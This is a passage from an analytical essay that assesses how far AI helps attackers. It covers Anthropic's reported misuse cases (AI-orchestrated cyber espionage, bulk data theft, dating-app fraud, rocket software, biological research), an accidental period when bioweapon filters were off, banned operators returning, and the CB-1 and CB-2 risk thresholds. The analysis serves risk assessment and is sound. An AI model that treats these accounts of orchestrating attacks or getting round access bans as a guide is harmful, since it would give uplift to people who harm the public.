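The evidence that skill matters less is a weak correlation, 0.28, between an account holder's apparent skill and the rest of the risk score. Skill therefore accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. But the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, and the most skilled may be the best at avoiding notice. Part of the score also measures how much the AI contributed, which could be largest for people with little skill. Skill could therefore strongly affect whether an attack succeeds and still have little relation to this score.

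The evidence for orchestration comes mainly from the 2025 espionage campaign. The group behind it received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in score to how the group linked its techniques. They could not count orchestration across all 832 accounts because the catalogue has no category for it.

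The best countable marker of high risk was the use of AI to move between machines inside a network the attacker had already entered. The 54 accounts that did this scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. An attacker usually needs this help only after completing the earlier stages, so the marker may partly reflect how far an attack had progressed.

The scoring method also differs from the O-ring model in that it adds its components instead of multiplying them. Traditional risk equations multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the total is zero if any of them is absent. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they want defenders to notice someone who has built a working tool even if there is no known victim yet. If their three components counted equally, an account with full marks on two and zero on the third would score 67 out of 100 by addition and zero by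 multiplication. Addition is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but a rise in the scores doesn't show that attacks have become more likely to succeed, and Guru and colleagues don't offer the scores as predictions of success.

If their conclusion is right, AI has replaced many requirements with one. Suppose an attack requires ten technical tasks and the attacker has a 50 percent chance of completing each. About one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If AI can do all ten tasks reliably, but the attacker has only a 50 percent chance of orchestrating it properly, half the attacks succeed. Orchestration is as hard as any one of the original tasks, but the attacker is about 500 times as likely to succeed because it is the only requirement left.

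Orchestration has also become easier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) finds that the 2025 espionage group's method has spread to every class of actor the company investigated. Publicly available software now reproduces much of what the group had to build, so one person's skill at orchestration can serve many others. In the newer cases, people mainly chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

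Attackers who depend on a company's model also need continued access to it. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to each case, but bans don't always last. The operator of one service that gave researchers covert access to Claude was back within days.

### Crime in bulk

The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes a political activist, several criminals and a state spy who each ran campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. These are the clearest published examples of AI taking the place of recruits. None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, so they may understate what those models could do for criminals.

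In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. One break-in exposed all the victims, so counting each as a separate success can make attackers look much more reliable than they are.

In one fraud case, people still had to do the tasks AI couldn't. A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. AI let the company run far more conversations, but it still had to recruit about one real person for every three invented ones. These recruits made live video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the apps were genuine.

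Success at this sort of crime is weak evidence that an attacker could cause a catastrophe. Criminals can profit even if most attempts fail, because they can abandon a well-defended target and try another. Suppose an attacker has an independent one-in-ten chance of success against each target. Across thirty targets, the chance of at least one success is 96 percent. If a catastrophe required the attacker to disable five particular systems at once, the chance would be one in 100,000.

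The second figure could be far too low if the five systems share a supplier, since one break-in might open all of them. Someone planning to disable several systems would probably look for a shared supplier. The case of the 200 customers shows that criminals can already exploit one, though stealing data this way is easier than causing mass harm.

### Weapons and biological research

Anthropic also found four groups using Claude to develop software for conventional weapons. These groups already had the relevant expertise and hardware. One of them, in northern Yemen, assigned different roles to several copies of Claude and used them in place of human software engineers. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours its members asked Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

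The failed rocket test fits the O-ring model because replacing the programmers was not enough to make the rocket work. But the fault could have been in the software or somewhere else, so the test doesn't identify the bottleneck. The group also returned with a new problem for the AI to solve, as people do when they are able to try again.

As far as Anthropic knows, the report's five biological cases are the first such evidence that any AI company has published. All involved working scientists whose research could lead to medicines or vaccines but might also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it considers intent impossible to judge reliably from such technical work. The scientists concealed their location or identity to use Claude, which looks suspicious, but people in countries where Anthropic offers no service have a reason to do this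 even if their research is harmless.

The help they received varied. One had Claude draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the statistical plan. Another exchanged thousands of messages with Anthropic's weakest models over several weeks, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. Two used Claude for computer work on molecules that could become drugs or poisons.

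These scientists already had training, institutional support and, in at least some cases, specialised laboratories. They therefore have the most to gain from useful help, but such scientists can usually already write applications and analyse data themselves. AI probably saved most of them time, but none of the cases shows that it gave them an ability the research could not have continued without.

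Motive is hard to assess even with full knowledge of the user. Anthropic gives the example of a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A harmful project needs somebody who intends harm, but that person may be a director who never uses the AI. A list of requirements that considers only the user's motive would miss such a project.

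None of the five cases involved a novice, but this is weak evidence about how many novices try, because Anthropic chose notable and novel cases, and only from people it detected using its own products. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the figure is not a count of attempts to build a weapon.

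From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons were accidentally off on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used one of its models to search the users' side of them. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that could not be attributed to the company's own teams or to deliberate safety testing, and found a handful with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

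This is reassuring only about very common misuse. If none of the 50,000 contractors tried to get help with a weapon, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 60 in a million on the rate of such attempts. Righetti's highest attempt rate was 0.3 a year per million able people. Even if every contractor had been able to carry out an attack, that rate would imply only 0.015 attempts a year among them. We should therefore expect to find none even if Righetti's rate were ten times too low. Anthropic also concluded from the lapse that it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about, so its published cases may leave out a good deal.

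### Anthropic's two thresholds

Because so few people attempt these attacks, developers also assess how much their models could help someone who tried. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. The weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

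CB-2 concerns new weapons and better-equipped people. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing such weapons. With the model's help, a well-resourced team would have to be able to do everything from design to release without recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need. Anthropic estimates that there are perhaps hundreds of these specialists. It has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes, and harm at the level of COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

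In terms of the O-ring model, CB-1 covers people who may do badly at many tasks, while CB-2 covers a team with one bottleneck. Suppose the team has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each of nine tasks and a 1 percent chance at the tenth, which needs the specialist. It would finish the project about 0.4 percent of the time. Perfect help with the first nine tasks would raise that only to 1 percent, but a model that succeeded at the tenth 90 percent of the time would raise it to 35 percent. If Anthropic is right about the bottleneck, it makes sense for the CB-2 threshold to focus on that task.

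OpenAI's approach to novices resembles CB-1. In June 2025 it expected its next models to reach a level at which they could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*. The level is a test of uplift because the assistance must be counterfactual.

The two companies differ more over computer attacks. Anthropic's policy has no separate catastrophic threshold for them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument that computer attacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. The published crimes support Anthropic's choice only weakly, because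 they involved less capable models and people who mostly wanted money or secrets.

### The judgements on recent models

In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic presents the CB-1 judgement as a finding in the system card's summary, but explains in the detailed discussion that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and that it has treated its recent models as though they do. So the judgement is partly a decision to apply strong safeguards, and it does not establish that novices could build a weapon.

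Anthropic's testing gives a reason to doubt that many could. Anthropic describes the processes involved as prone to failure and often full of bottlenecks. Some quantities the model gave testers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while users who didn't know how carried them forward. The people CB-1 covers would therefore be the most likely to let an early mistake ruin the later steps. Even so, AI could multiply a novice's chance of success many times and still leave it small, and that increase might be enough to count as significant help.

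Anthropic gave four reasons for deciding that the model fell short of CB-2. The model was weak at generating new ideas, had poor strategic judgement, was badly calibrated on technical matters, and made mistakes that took significant expertise to catch. The last reason bears most directly on whether AI can replace a specialist, because a team would still need one to check the model's work.

Only a few people gave the ratings behind this judgement. Biology experts gave the model a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two of the chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. But in a defensive planning exercise, graders could not reliably tell teams of generalists from teams of specialists, which suggests that AI already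 makes up for some missing expertise in planning.

In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called its decision that the model fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for the model's predecessors. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. The company took a similar position in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers all its models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its models might give the relevant actors significant uplift but did not meet the new CB-2 threshold.

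Anthropic had changed the definition during the year. The April wording, reproduced in *CB Threat Models*, covered models that could "significantly help" a team, such as one with moderate resources and expert support, and required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The July wording lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19 but raises the required help, because the model must substitute for scarce experts. Under the April wording, Mythos 5 might have given enough help to qualify, though it is unclear whether the potential damage would have been large enough.

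The new wording makes sense for a team held back mainly by the lack of a specialist. Mowshowitz accepts that AI substituting for experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. A team might use AI to find a simpler design that needs no specialist. Another team, perhaps one working for a state, might already have a specialist. AI that made such a team slightly better at every task could considerably raise its chance of finishing without replacing anybody. Neither CB-1 nor the new CB-2 clearly covers that kind of help.

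Anthropic's safeguards go somewhat further than its thresholds require. Anthropic restricted access to the advanced biological abilities of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it judged that neither had reached CB-2. According to Mowshowitz, it made the same judgement about Mythos 5.2 in November.
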